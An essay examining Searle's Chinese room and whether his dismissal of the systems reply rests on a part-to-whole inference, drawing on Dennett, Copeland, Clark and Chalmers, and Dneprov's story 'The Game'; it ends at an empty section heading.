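# Searle's Dismissal of the Systems Reply: Does an Argument about Wholes and Parts Support It?

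## What Searle said about the person and the bits of paper

The Chinese room is a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand a language just by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, with 27 commentaries by other researchers. In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. The person still understands no Chinese, so Searle argued that a computer running the same program doesn't understand any either.

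Many critics answered Searle with the systems reply, which says that the person is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and the paper, and that perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though the person does not. Searle found this hard to take seriously, and critics complain that he never explained why a whole cannot do what its parts cannot. The complaint is partly right. Searle gave four answers in quick succession. One does little more than express disbelief, but the other three are arguments, whether or not they are good ones.

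### The room and its target

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used as his example a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a human reader says no, although the story never states this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants.

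Searle then imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch to those in another purely by their shapes. The rules also tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script (the general information about restaurants), the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". In time the programmers get so good at writing rules, and he gets so good at following them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. They also ask him questions in English about English stories, which he answers in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good to a reader outside, but he knows what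 the English ones are about and has no idea that the Chinese ones concern hamburgers.

In this report, the operator is the person who follows the rules. Searle's target was a view he named strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He also accepted that a machine could think, since he counted brains as machines, but he denied that running a program could ever be enough by itself for thought.

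Searle's diagnosis relies on a distinction from linguistics between syntax, which concerns the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics, which concerns what the symbols mean. He held that a program has only syntax. In an April 1982 review for The New York Review of Books, he gave the example of a pocket calculator, which displays "9" when someone keys in "3 x 3 =" but doesn't understand that "9" means nine, or that anything means anything. Likewise, the operator has the Chinese symbols and the rules for handling them but can't learn from them what any symbol means.

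### The systems reply and four answers to it

Searle had tried the example on people working in artificial intelligence, and he listed their objections with the universities where he had heard them. The systems reply came first, labelled "Berkeley". In his wording, the operator is only one part of a larger system, and "the system does understand the story". The system includes a large ledger of rules, scratch paper and pencils for calculations, and "data banks" of Chinese symbols. People who defend this reply agree with Searle that the operator understands no Chinese. They think he has asked about the wrong thing, much as if someone had asked whether a computer's processor, rather than the computer, could play chess.

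Searle first imagined that the operator memorises the rules and the symbols and does every calculation in his head. He can even work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, "because the system is just a part of him."

Laid out in steps, the memorising answer looks like this:

1. After the memorising, everything in the system is inside the operator.
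2. The operator does not understand Chinese.
3. If a person does not understand Chinese, no part of that person does.
4. So the memorised system does not understand Chinese.

Searle states the first two steps outright but not the third, which the conclusion requires. He also needs a way to apply the conclusion to the original room, where the rules were on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* supplies one: if the operator gains no understanding by taking the rules and notebooks into his head, then, on Searle's reasoning, there was none in the room to begin with. That assumes that moving the rules from paper to memory would not destroy any understanding. A critic can use the case of a person who has memorised the whole system to attack either this assumption or the unstated third step. But both are premises in an argument, so Searle has offered a reason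 for dismissing the systems reply.

Searle wrote that he felt "somewhat embarrassed" to give even the memorising answer to the systems reply, because the theory seemed to him "so implausible to start with". He described it as the idea that the person knows no Chinese and yet "somehow the conjunction of that person and bits of paper might understand" it. He added that he could not easily imagine how anyone who was not "in the grip of an ideology" would find this plausible.

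Searle offers no premise here about persons or paper. He reports how the view strikes him and then guesses at why it strikes other people differently, which gives a reader who doesn't share his reaction no reason to change their mind. Perhaps "somehow" hints at an argument, since it suggests that his opponents need to explain how the conjunction could understand anything. They may well need to, but the lack of an explanation of how a whole does something is weak evidence that the whole does not do it.

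Searle calls the person-and-paper view "implausible", but summaries tend to use stronger words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* has him contending that the view is "just ridiculous", and places this after his other objections, so an aside looks like his conclusion. The 1980 paper does use the word "absurd", but about two other things. One is the consequences of the systems reply, discussed below. The other is the view that a man and a set of water pipes might jointly understand Chinese, in a variant where the pipes copy the connections in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle supports this second charge in the same sentence by reminding the reader that the man could run the whole network in his imagination, which is the memorising answer again.

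Two years later, the phrase "bits of paper" led to a quarrel. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter had reprinted Searle's paper in their anthology *The Mind's I*, and in their commentary they misquoted him five times as saying "a few slips of paper". Searle protested in his review of the book that he had never said it. Dennett apologised in a letter to The New York Review of Books that June, but he maintained that Searle was ridiculing the systems reply with a phrase that made the system sound tiny. He suggested that a person together with the whole Library of Congress and its staff sounds much more like something that could have powers its parts lack.

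Dennett's letter also quotes a private explanation from Searle, who had told him that the point of calling them just bits of paper was that they add nothing to the "neurophysiological powers of the man's brain". That premise is true, but as Dennett pointed out, defenders of the systems reply attribute understanding to the whole, and none of them thinks the paper improves the operator's brain. To reach a conclusion about the whole, Searle would also need to assume that only something with the causal powers of a brain can understand, and that the brain and paper together lack the powers needed for Chinese. He did believe something close to this; near the end of the 1980 paper he lists stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes as "the wrong kind of stuff" to have mental states. But in his published response to Dennett, he said that the remark about the brain's powers was not meant as an answer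 to the systems reply. The later explanation therefore helps explain his reaction, but it does not make the 1980 remark an argument.

After confessing his embarrassment, Searle took up a version of the reply in which the operator who has memorised everything contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He objected that the two are not remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason he could find for saying that the Chinese subsystem understands was that its answers match a native speaker's and a program connects the questions to the answers. That means the system would pass the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if it can pass for human in conversation. But Searle meant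 the room to cast doubt on whether passing that test is enough. He concluded that the systems reply "begs the question by insisting without argument that the system must understand Chinese."

To beg the question here is to take for granted an answer to the point in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder, in front of an audience that disagrees about whether it is murder. Searle's charge includes the premise that good answers and a program are the only grounds anyone has given for the systems reply. If he is right about that, the reply lacks support, but it could still be true, and the charge gives no reason to think that a whole must lack what its parts lack.

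Searle's wording also changes. When he first states the systems reply, the system "does" understand. In the bits-of-paper remark, the conjunction "might" understand. By the time he accuses his opponents of begging the question, they are insisting that the system "must" understand. The accusation depends on the word "must", because that claim needs an argument. The claim that the system might understand needs much less support, since Searle claims to have shown that no program could ever be enough for understanding, and a possibility he has not ruled out leaves that unproved.

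The philosopher Jack Copeland built a separate objection on this difference. Robert Damper reports in *The Chinese Room Argument* that Copeland agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question, but offers instead what he calls the logical reply: the fact that the operator does not understand Chinese does not entail that the room does not. This leaves open whether the room understands. Damper, a computer scientist, thinks the distinction achieves little, since one can read the systems reply as saying only that understanding could reside in the whole. That seems right, so Searle's charge of begging the question has force against someone who uses the systems reply to establish strong AI, which is a claim about what any system with the right program must have, but not against someone who uses it to show that Searle has not refuted strong AI.

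Searle's last answer was that the systems reply would appear to have "independently absurd" consequences. If the right input and output with a program in between are enough for understanding, then all sorts of organs understand things too. At some level of description, he argued, his stomach, heart and liver all process information and run any number of programs. He saw no principled way to say that the Chinese system understands but the stomach doesn't.

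He also anticipated the obvious protest that a stomach takes in food, whereas the Chinese system takes in information. He replied that, from the operator's point of view, the Chinese contains no more information than the food does. The programmers and interpreters outside the room treat the symbols as information, and they could treat the traffic through his digestive organs the same way. The stomach objection therefore has two premises. The first is that if the systems reply is correct, stomachs understand. The second is that stomachs do not understand, which Searle expects everyone to accept whatever they think about the room (this is the point of "independently"). The first premise is the doubtful one, and comparing a computer with a stomach can test it. Searle has again given readers reasons they can dispute, so the complaint that he offers none is true of the bits-of-paper remark but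 not of the passage around it.

### Two things "reductive argument" could mean

A critic who calls Searle's dismissal a reductive argument might mean either of two things. One is a *reductio ad absurdum*, or reductio for short, which rejects a claim because something absurd follows from it. The other is a part-to-whole inference, which concludes that a whole lacks some property because one or all of its parts lack it. The two are similar only in name, and a reductio can be sound without mentioning parts.

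The stomach objection is a reductio, and so is an example from Searle's 1982 review. He imagines a computer made of old beer cans, connected to levers and powered by windmills, that runs a program simulating thirst. At the end, a can pops up with the words "I am thirsty" on it. Searle argued that if strong AI is true, this computer must really be thirsty. When Dennett did not contest that description of his view, Searle remarked that Dennett had accepted what was meant as a reductio of it.

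One can set out the whole Chinese room argument the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. Its reconstruction, lightly reworded, runs:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

These lines do not argue from parts to a whole, but the first is about the computing system that runs the program, and the second is about Searle. If Searle in the room is that system, the argument works. If he is only a component of it, the second line is false as it stands, because he carries out the steps but the larger system runs the program. Searle identified himself with the system, writing that in the Chinese case "the computer is me". The systems reply rejects that identification. Anyone who gives it up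 and still wants to conclude that the system understands nothing needs a further step, and it is tempting to infer the system's ignorance from the operator's.

In 1982, Dennett accused Searle of inferring that the whole system doesn't understand from the fact that its parts don't. Searle answered that this "is not and has never been my argument". He accepted that wholes can have features their parts lack, and gave the liquidity of water as an example. He said his objection was that neither the operator nor the larger system has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols.

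In 1980 Searle never wrote that the system fails to understand because its parts fail to. But in 1982, when he has to show that the larger system has no semantics, he asks the reader to imagine the operator memorising everything, and argues again that the system contains nothing that is not in the man. The claim about meaning was supposed to make the question of parts and wholes irrelevant, but he supports it with an argument about what the system and the man contain. Anyone who doubts the memorising answer will therefore also doubt this support for the claim about meaning.

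### Which is the part and which is the whole

The fallacy of composition is the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole, and the fallacy of division is the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both with an investigative team. It would be a fallacy of composition to conclude that the team is excellent because every member is an excellent researcher, since the members may be unable to work together. It would be a fallacy of division to conclude that every member is an excellent researcher because the team is excellent, since the team may depend on somebody who does the administration and no research. The same mistakes are possible when something is missing, such as assuming that a whole doesn't understand Chinese because its parts don't, or that the parts don't because the whole doesn't.

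In the original room, the operator is part of the system. Someone who argues that the system cannot understand Chinese because the operator does not is reasoning from part to whole, and if the reasoning is bad, the fallacy is composition. Once the operator memorises the rules, he is the whole and the system is, in Searle's phrase, just a part of him. The reasoning then goes from what the whole person lacks to what a part of him must lack, so if it is bad, the fallacy is division.

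Damper distinguishes these inferences. Copeland's logical reply addresses the inference from the operator to the room. A different objection addresses what Damper calls the "outdoor version", in which the operator has the rules in his head. According to this objection, which Damper says the philosopher John Haugeland called the "part-whole fallacy", the fact that Searle as a whole does not understand Chinese does not entail that no part of him does.

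A critic can block the step from operator to room by pointing to wholes that do things none of their parts can do, and there are plenty of these. Such examples do not answer the memorising argument, where the critic needs a part that can do what the whole person cannot. That requirement sounds stranger, at least at first, which may be why Searle thought his answer to the systems reply was "quite simple".

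## A person working with pencil and paper

Searle's remark about the person and the bits of paper works only if it seems absurd that the two together could have an ability the person lacks. People have worked with paper for centuries, so we can check this against many ordinary cases before returning to the Chinese room.

### Long multiplication and the paper machine

Hardly anyone can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head, but most people who learned long multiplication at school could do it on paper in an afternoon. The method takes 400 single-digit multiplications, one for each pairing of a digit in the first number with a digit in the second, and produces twenty rows to add up. The person does the single-digit steps and follows a rule about where to write each result, while the paper stores the results in columns that separate the hundreds from the thousands. Without the paper,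 the person still knows every rule but soon loses track of the digits.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, reduces the case to a man who can only add single digits and carry. To multiply 3 by 4, he writes down a running total and a counter. He adds 3 to the total and 1 to the counter, and repeats this until the counter reads 4. The total is then 12. He can multiply 34 by 27 with a nested version of the same procedure. Longer numbers take more steps and more paper, but the rules stay the same. Choi cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and concludes that the paper is necessary for any calculation of more than a few steps.

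We naturally credit the ability to the person and treat the paper as a tool, as when we say "she multiplied the numbers", but this description is awkward when the person has no idea what the work is for. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand, and he wrote one that played chess. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the operator of such a machine need not know how to play chess, or even that strings like "N–QB7" are chess moves. Turing had already written such programs during the Second World War, for clerks who did not need to know what their calculations were for.

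The operator of the chess machine finds the next instruction and applies it. The paper holds the instructions, the current position and the intermediate results. Someone playing against the machine from outside the room faces an opponent, and it would be strange to say that this opponent is the operator, who couldn't tell you which side was winning. One question in the encyclopedia is whether the system plays chess or only simulates playing it. That distinction is hard to draw for chess moves, since a move can take the queen however it was produced. A critic could insist that playing requires wanting to win. In that case nothing in the room plays, but the operator and the paper together still produce good moves, which the operator can't do alone.

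### A notebook and a cockpit

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that paper can even be part of what somebody believes. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers. If a twin of Otto's had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would walk to 51st Street, although he and Otto were identical from the skin inwards.

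Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. They argue that this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what he does, like explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. If they are right, Otto writes, reads and walks, the notebook stores the address, and together they retain what Otto alone would lose.

This helps the systems reply less than it might seem to. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's beliefs. He consults it constantly, can get at it easily, automatically accepts the information he finds there, and consciously accepted that information in the past (they are unsure whether this last feature is necessary). The operator in the room also consults his rulebook constantly and easily. But he can't accept what the Chinese sentences say, because he doesn't know what they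 say, so the rulebook gives him no beliefs about hamburgers. Clark and Chalmers also allow that experiences may depend only on what is inside the head, which matters because Searle came to link understanding closely with consciousness. Their argument does count against the view that paper can't be part of a mind simply because it is outside the skull.

In a 1995 study, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins took a whole airliner cockpit as his unit of analysis. A jet slowing to land extends flaps and slats, which change the shape of its wings. Its minimum safe speed depends on that shape and on the aircraft's weight. The crew look up the speeds on a printed card and mark them with small movable markers around the edge of the airspeed dial. A pilot can then check the needle against a marker instead of recalling a number. UC San Diego's *How a cockpit remembers its speeds*, a course guide to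 the study, describes the cockpit itself as computing and remembering the speed for each wing setting, and mentions the division of labour and redundant processing that make this robust.

The pilots read, set and check the speeds, and the card and markers store them. A pilot could forget a speed immediately after setting the marker, and the crew would still fly at the right speed. Hutchins concluded that the cognitive properties of such a system can "differ radically" from those of the people in it. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* finds that his account falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system but is still better than studying pilots one at a time. Even if "remembers" is a figure of speech, the speeds are successfully tracked, and no single pilot's memory accounts for that.

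Searle's word "conjunction" does not describe any of these cases well. A person asleep next to a stack of paper is a conjunction of person and paper, and so is a person who has dropped the pages and put them back in the wrong order, but neither can multiply anything. Clark and Chalmers call the working arrangement a coupled system. The person and the outside object act on each other, and taking the object away lowers performance much as removing part of the brain would. They give the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that mentally turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, whereas turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it fits.

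The systems reply is about a process of this kind, in which the operator applies rules to some marks, writes down new marks and then applies the rules to those. Searle could accept this correction and still say that the process, however well organised, is only syntax.

### Whether anyone knows what the marks mean

Searle's best answer to these examples is that nearly all of them include someone who understands. The person doing long multiplication knows that "7" means seven. Otto can read, and he knows what a museum is. The pilots know what airspeed is and what happens to an aircraft that flies too slowly. In these cases paper helps people who already understand what the marks are about, whereas nobody in the room understands what the Chinese is about.

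The paper machine is an exception, and long multiplication can easily be made into another. Suppose somebody replaces the ten digits with unfamiliar squiggles and gives the person tables showing which squiggles to write down for each pair, without mentioning numbers. A patient person would still arrive at the right product, without knowing that it was a product. Searle could reply that this counts as multiplication only for people outside who read the squiggles as numbers. But that reply depends on his separate claim that symbols have no meaning except to someone who understands them, not on whether a person and some paper are an implausible pair.

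A person and some paper can together do things that the person can't do alone, even when the person has no idea what is being done. So there is nothing absurd in general about such a pair having an ability that the person lacks, but this doesn't show that the pair can understand. We judge multiplication and chess moves by results, and Searle and his critics disagree about whether we should judge understanding that way too.

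### What the rulebook must contain

In April 2026, Choi argued that Searle's rulebook could not be a list of questions with an answer next to each, although Searle makes it sound like one when he writes that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". People outside the room can ask, in Chinese, for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, and a finite book can't list infinitely many answers. Its section on arithmetic must therefore contain a general method, and Choi thinks the same is true of geography, history and anything else that people might ask about without limit.

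Choi supports this with a measure he calls intelligence density, log N / C, where N is the number of independent answers a system can give and C is the length of its full description. Answers are independent if you can't work them out from each other. He estimates that the school method of multiplication, including the single-digit table, takes about 800 bits to write down. For n-digit numbers, log N is about 6.6n, so the density is about 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and about 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising. The density of a lookup table falls towards zero, because each new answer needs a new entry. Choi says a system "knows" a subject if its density grows without limit while its description stays the same length.

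The first part of this is a little too strong. A Turing test ends at some point, and a native speaker of Chinese would give up on a thousand-digit multiplication, so a rulebook could pass without covering every possible question. Choi has a fallback, though. A book with a reply to every possible conversation of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, would need 10^400 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Any rulebook that could physically exist would have to contain general methods.

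Choi denies that he is defending the systems reply. He does not claim that the room "as a whole" knows. He writes that the rulebook must know, because it contains the computation that generalises. This is hard to accept, because a closed book can't answer questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar point to Dennett, that a program lying on a shelf can't cause even a simple addition. Later in the same paper, Choi measures C for the "entire system", including whatever drives the repetition, and draws the boundary around everything that contributes to the output, which in the room includes the operator. This second version seems better, and it puts Choi closer to the systems reply than he admits. Both versions attribute the knowledge to something other than the operator.

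Choi also limits his claims. He leaves consciousness out, reserves the word "understanding" for the way a system acquires or changes its rules, and describes his account as a competitor to Searle's rather than a refutation on Searle's own terms. By his definition, an 800-bit method of multiplication knows multiplication. Searle could agree and still say that, like the calculator, it understands nothing. But Choi's argument does rule out the picture of the book as a list, a picture that makes the systems reply look sillier than it is.

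### How big the room would be

It is easy to picture a person working through the rules of Schank's restaurant program by hand. Current chatbots run on language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time by doing arithmetic with a huge set of stored numbers called parameters. The table gives an illustrative calculation of the work an operator would face, assuming one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, a common rule of thumb. A model with 7 billion parameters is small, and Choi uses a trillion as a rough figure for a large language model.

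| Illustrative figures | 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for one token | 14 billion | 2 trillion |
| Time for one token, at one operation per second without a break | about 440 years | about 63,000 years |
| Pages needed, at 1,000 numbers per page | 7 million | 1 billion |

With the smaller model, a reply of 100 tokens would take about 44,000 years. "Bits of paper" is a poor description of either column.

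In his 1980 commentary on Searle's paper, Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story whose variations lead people to the same reaction. He liked and used such stories himself, but he thought this one was misleading. A program that could really hold a conversation would need memory, knowledge of the world and much other internal structure. Searle never denied this, but his story gives readers no reason to think about it. The pseudonymous blogger Zinbiel makes the same complaint more concretely in *Searle's Inside Man*. Readers imagine a few calculations on a single card, treat everything else in the room as a prop, and then judge the whole system by that card.

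Zinbiel reports a reply from Searle's defenders that a more complex program would take up more of the operator's time without giving him any more insight. That is true, and size alone doesn't produce understanding, since seven million pages of random numbers would produce no more of it than one page. But Dennett's charge requires only that readers who feel sure the system understands nothing have not imagined the system. They mostly leave out its structure, and the number of pages gives a rough idea of how much structure there is.

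Dennett further argued in 1987 that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to react is not intelligent in practice. This argument is awkward for anyone defending the room itself, because an operator who needs 440 years per token would fail the test, and only the fast computer would pass. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, arguing that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. Maudlin seems to be right about understanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

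### Incredulity as evidence

Disbelief is sometimes good evidence. If someone claimed that a pebble was doing algebra, you would be right to reject the claim before finding an argument against it. Disbelief is evidence against a claim only to the extent that you would have reacted differently if the claim had been true. In Searle's Chinese room, we doubt that the system understands Chinese because we imagine the operator's ignorance of it, and the operator would be just as ignorant even if the system did understand.

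Zinbiel imagines an operator with brain damage who follows each rule reliably and then forgets it. The room's answers are as good as before, but nobody would ask this man whether the room understands Chinese. An operator with a normal memory is only somewhat better placed, since he can't keep millions of pages in mind either. Zinbiel also imagines a room with two slots. Someone posts the question "Do you know what we've been discussing?" in English through one and in Chinese through the other. The operator answers the English question from his own brain and says he doesn't really know. He answers the Chinese question by following the rules, which produce the reply "Of course I know." A program with no understanding might give that reply too, so it doesn't prove anything about the room, but the example shows that the operator's "no" is a report about himself.

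In 1990, Paul and Patricia Churchland offered a comparison from physics. Someone waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker later explained that the magnet does produce waves, but they are much too slow for anyone to see. He thought Searle had slowed computation down in the same way, until people no longer recognised it as understanding. The comparison is a good reason not to trust that reaction, but it gives no positive reason to think that fast computation is understanding, because physicists have a theory that explains why fast waves are light, and nobody has an equally well-established theory of understanding.

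The philosopher Ned Block, who also commented on Searle's paper in 1980, argued that we should sometimes give up our intuitions about which things can think. He said we might have to adjust our concept of understanding if certain robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as us. In *AI prediction case study 3*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh list the intuitions that Searle's argument needs, including that the room only manipulates symbols and that humans do something more. They conclude that the argument won't persuade people who don't share those intuitions, and that nobody should accept it just because Searle is an expert, since other philosophers disagree with him.

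In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, though some philosophers may not have answered every question. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists one of them as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" According to SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 67% said that it doesn't understand and 18% said that it does.

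Most of these philosophers share Searle's verdict, and anyone who thinks the room obviously does understand should take that seriously. But 18% of them think it does understand, and ideology is hardly the only possible explanation for a view that common. Respondents also weren't asked for their reasons, and a philosopher can deny that the room understands while rejecting Searle's argument. The Churchlands, for example, rejected the argument but thought the room used the wrong kind of computation. SelfAwarePatterns reports that 33% of respondents were functionalists about consciousness, defining it by what a system does rather than what it is made of. If the two groups of respondents were similar, many functionalists must have declined to say that the room understands. The 67% therefore probably includes philosophers who think that a different program, or the same program in a robot that can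 see and move, would understand Chinese.

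## A company and a crowd

Paper lets one person do more without adding another person. A company or a crowd adds hundreds or thousands of people, and philosophers on both sides have used such groups to test whether the parts' ignorance shows anything about the whole.

### The cleaner and the pyjamas

Copeland (1993), in *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, reduced Searle's original argument to one premise and a conclusion. Slightly reworded, they are:

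- Premise: no amount of symbol handling by the operator enables the operator to understand Chinese.
- Conclusion: no amount of symbol handling by the operator enables the system to understand Chinese.

An argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are true. Copeland showed that this one is invalid by giving another argument with the same form. Bill, a cleaner, has never sold pyjamas to Korea, but it doesn't follow that the company he works for never has. Copeland thinks readers miss the flaw because Searle's story involves both an operator and a system, and Searle asks only the operator whether he understands.

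An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. Bill's company may never have sold pyjamas to anybody, and Copeland thinks that the system doesn't understand when it runs Schank's program. His objection to Searle's argument is therefore separate from the systems reply, which he and Searle both criticize for simply assuming that the system understands.

In 2002 Copeland replaced the pyjama example with one about tax. The operator may have no taxable assets in Japan, he wrote, but that doesn't mean that the organisation he belongs to has none. Damper calls this argument "clearly fallacious". Company law creates organisations that can hold taxable assets so that they can stand in for an individual. Damper considers this quite unlike the Chinese room.

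This fails as a criticism of Copeland's logic. One case with a true premise and a false conclusion is enough to show that a form of argument is invalid, whatever the case is about. For example, "All cats are animals and all dogs are animals, so all cats are dogs" shows that the same form is invalid in arguments about chemistry too.

Damper is right, though, that the example has limited reach. When a sales clerk signs a contract, the company has sold something because the law counts the clerk's act as the company's, but no law could make a room understand Chinese. A reader can therefore accept that the argument's bare form is invalid and still suspect that understanding is harder for a whole to acquire than sales or assets are.

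The pyjama example has another weakness, which Damper doesn't mention. If Bill's company did sell pyjamas to Korea, somebody else in the company presumably arranged the sale. But there is nobody else in the room, and nobody thinks the paper understands Chinese by itself. Searle's supporters could give up the inference from one part's failure to understand and argue instead from the failure of every part.

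### Premises that would close the gap

Searle could also keep the inference and make it valid by adding a premise. The table lists six candidates, each with its main difficulty.

| Added premise | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The operator is the whole system. | This is false while the rules are on paper. |
| The system is part of the operator, and no part of a person can do what the person can't. | The first half is true only if he has memorised everything, and Copeland rejects the second half, which he calls the Part-Of principle. |
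| A whole can't do anything that one of its parts can't do. | Bill's company is a counterexample. |
| A whole understands only if at least one of its parts does. | This seems to rule out brains, since no single brain cell understands anything. |
| The system has nothing relevant to understanding that the operator lacks. | Someone has to say what is relevant. |
| Handling symbols by their shapes is never enough for meaning. | If this is true, the argument doesn't need the operator. |

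Searle can't comfortably hold either of the general claims about wholes and parts. He accepted that wholes can have features their parts lack, and he told Dennett that he saw nothing odd in saying his brain understands English.

Searle came closer to claiming that the system has nothing relevant that the operator lacks. In a 1999 summary that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have." It is reasonable to think that the operator, who sees every symbol and can look up every rule, would be well placed to find any clue they contained to what the Chinese means. But having access to a set of rules, as the operator of Turing's chess machine does, is different from being a process that those rules organise. The system could have a kind of organisation that the operator lacks and wouldn't find by searching the room.

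Searle would answer that organised symbols are still only symbols. That is the last premise in the table, and it is the one he relied on most. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his 1990 version:

1. Programs are syntactic.
2. Minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

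This argument applies equally to the operator, the paper and the system, and it never moves from a part to a whole. But the claim that syntax isn't sufficient needs support, and according to the encyclopedia, most readers think the Chinese room itself provides it. The operator's ignorance supports the claim only if it shows that nothing else in the room grasps any meaning either. Searle needed the extra premise to establish that, so using the room to support the premise is circular.

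Searle could escape the circle by defending the claim about syntax on other grounds. In a 2002 essay that Damper quotes, he called it a fundamental logical truth that "syntax is not semantics". It is easy to accept that the two differ, but his argument needs the stronger claim that no arrangement of syntax could ever produce semantics. Haugeland objected that Searle was attacking a straw man. On Haugeland's account, a program must be something a physical machine can run, with real causes and effects, and serious work in artificial intelligence is a proposal about which causes produce a mind. Searle could reply that the causes in a computer are the wrong ones, but he would then be arguing about computers and brains, and what the operator knows would not settle that argument.

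### Fourteen hundred students and a Portuguese sentence

The argument that a whole doesn't understand because none of its parts do is older than the Chinese room. *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), a short story by a Soviet physicist writing under a pseudonym, describes a congress of 1,400 young mathematicians who agree to spend a Sunday in a stadium playing a "purely mathematical game". Professor Zarubin seats them in numbered blocks. Each player receives binary numbers from a neighbour, performs a simple operation on them and passes the result on. The narrator removes everything after the first four digits. He has handled at least seventy numbers by the third hour, so if he is typical, the players carry out roughly 100,000 of these steps before the game ends.

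The next day Zarubin asks whether anyone knows what they were doing, and some guess that it was a test of attention. He asks who speaks Portuguese, and everyone laughs because nobody does. He then reads out a Portuguese sentence and tells them that they translated it into Russian. In English, their version is "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator thinks of the student from Saratov. The crowd had been imitating a real Soviet computer, the Ural. The Georgians stored the program, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar and the Russians had the dictionary.

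Most of the audience decides that machines can't think. One delegate, Anton Golovin, objects that he and the others had only acted as switches or neurons, and that nobody said each neuron has its own thoughts. "A thought is the joint product of numerous neurons!" This is the systems reply, 19 years before Searle gave it that name. Zarubin answers that the air in the stadium must then have been stuffed with "machine superthoughts" that none of the thinking elements knew about, and Golovin sits down.

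He gave up too easily. A joint product doesn't have to float in the air above the people who produce it, and Zarubin's joke, like Searle's remark about bits of paper, makes the view sound silly without showing what is wrong with it. Zarubin does then argue that even the students, who can think, had no idea what they were doing, so there is no point in discussing the thoughts of a device built from radio tubes and semiconductors, which can't think at all.

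His premise is stronger than the one about Bill. No student in another block knew Portuguese and did the translating, so a critic can't reply that he asked the wrong person. But "no part understands, so the whole doesn't" is still invalid as it stands, and the story contains a counterexample to arguments of that form. None of the students could translate the sentence alone, but together they did. Their work counts as a translation without any law making it one, so Damper's complaint about companies doesn't apply.

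The pattern does hold for some properties, such as location. If none of the students is outside the stadium, the crowd isn't outside it. Zarubin needs a reason to think that understanding is like location rather than translating, and he doesn't offer one.

He is still probably right about his own machine. It had a dictionary and some grammar, and it produced "ekkedt" without anything in it registering a problem, whereas a person who understood the sentence would have seen at once that the last word was wrong. This failure supports his verdict better than the students' ignorance does, because it concerns what the whole machine could do. A machine that caught the mistake, asked about it and explained the proverb would be a harder case, even if its human parts knew just as little.

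### A nation with radios

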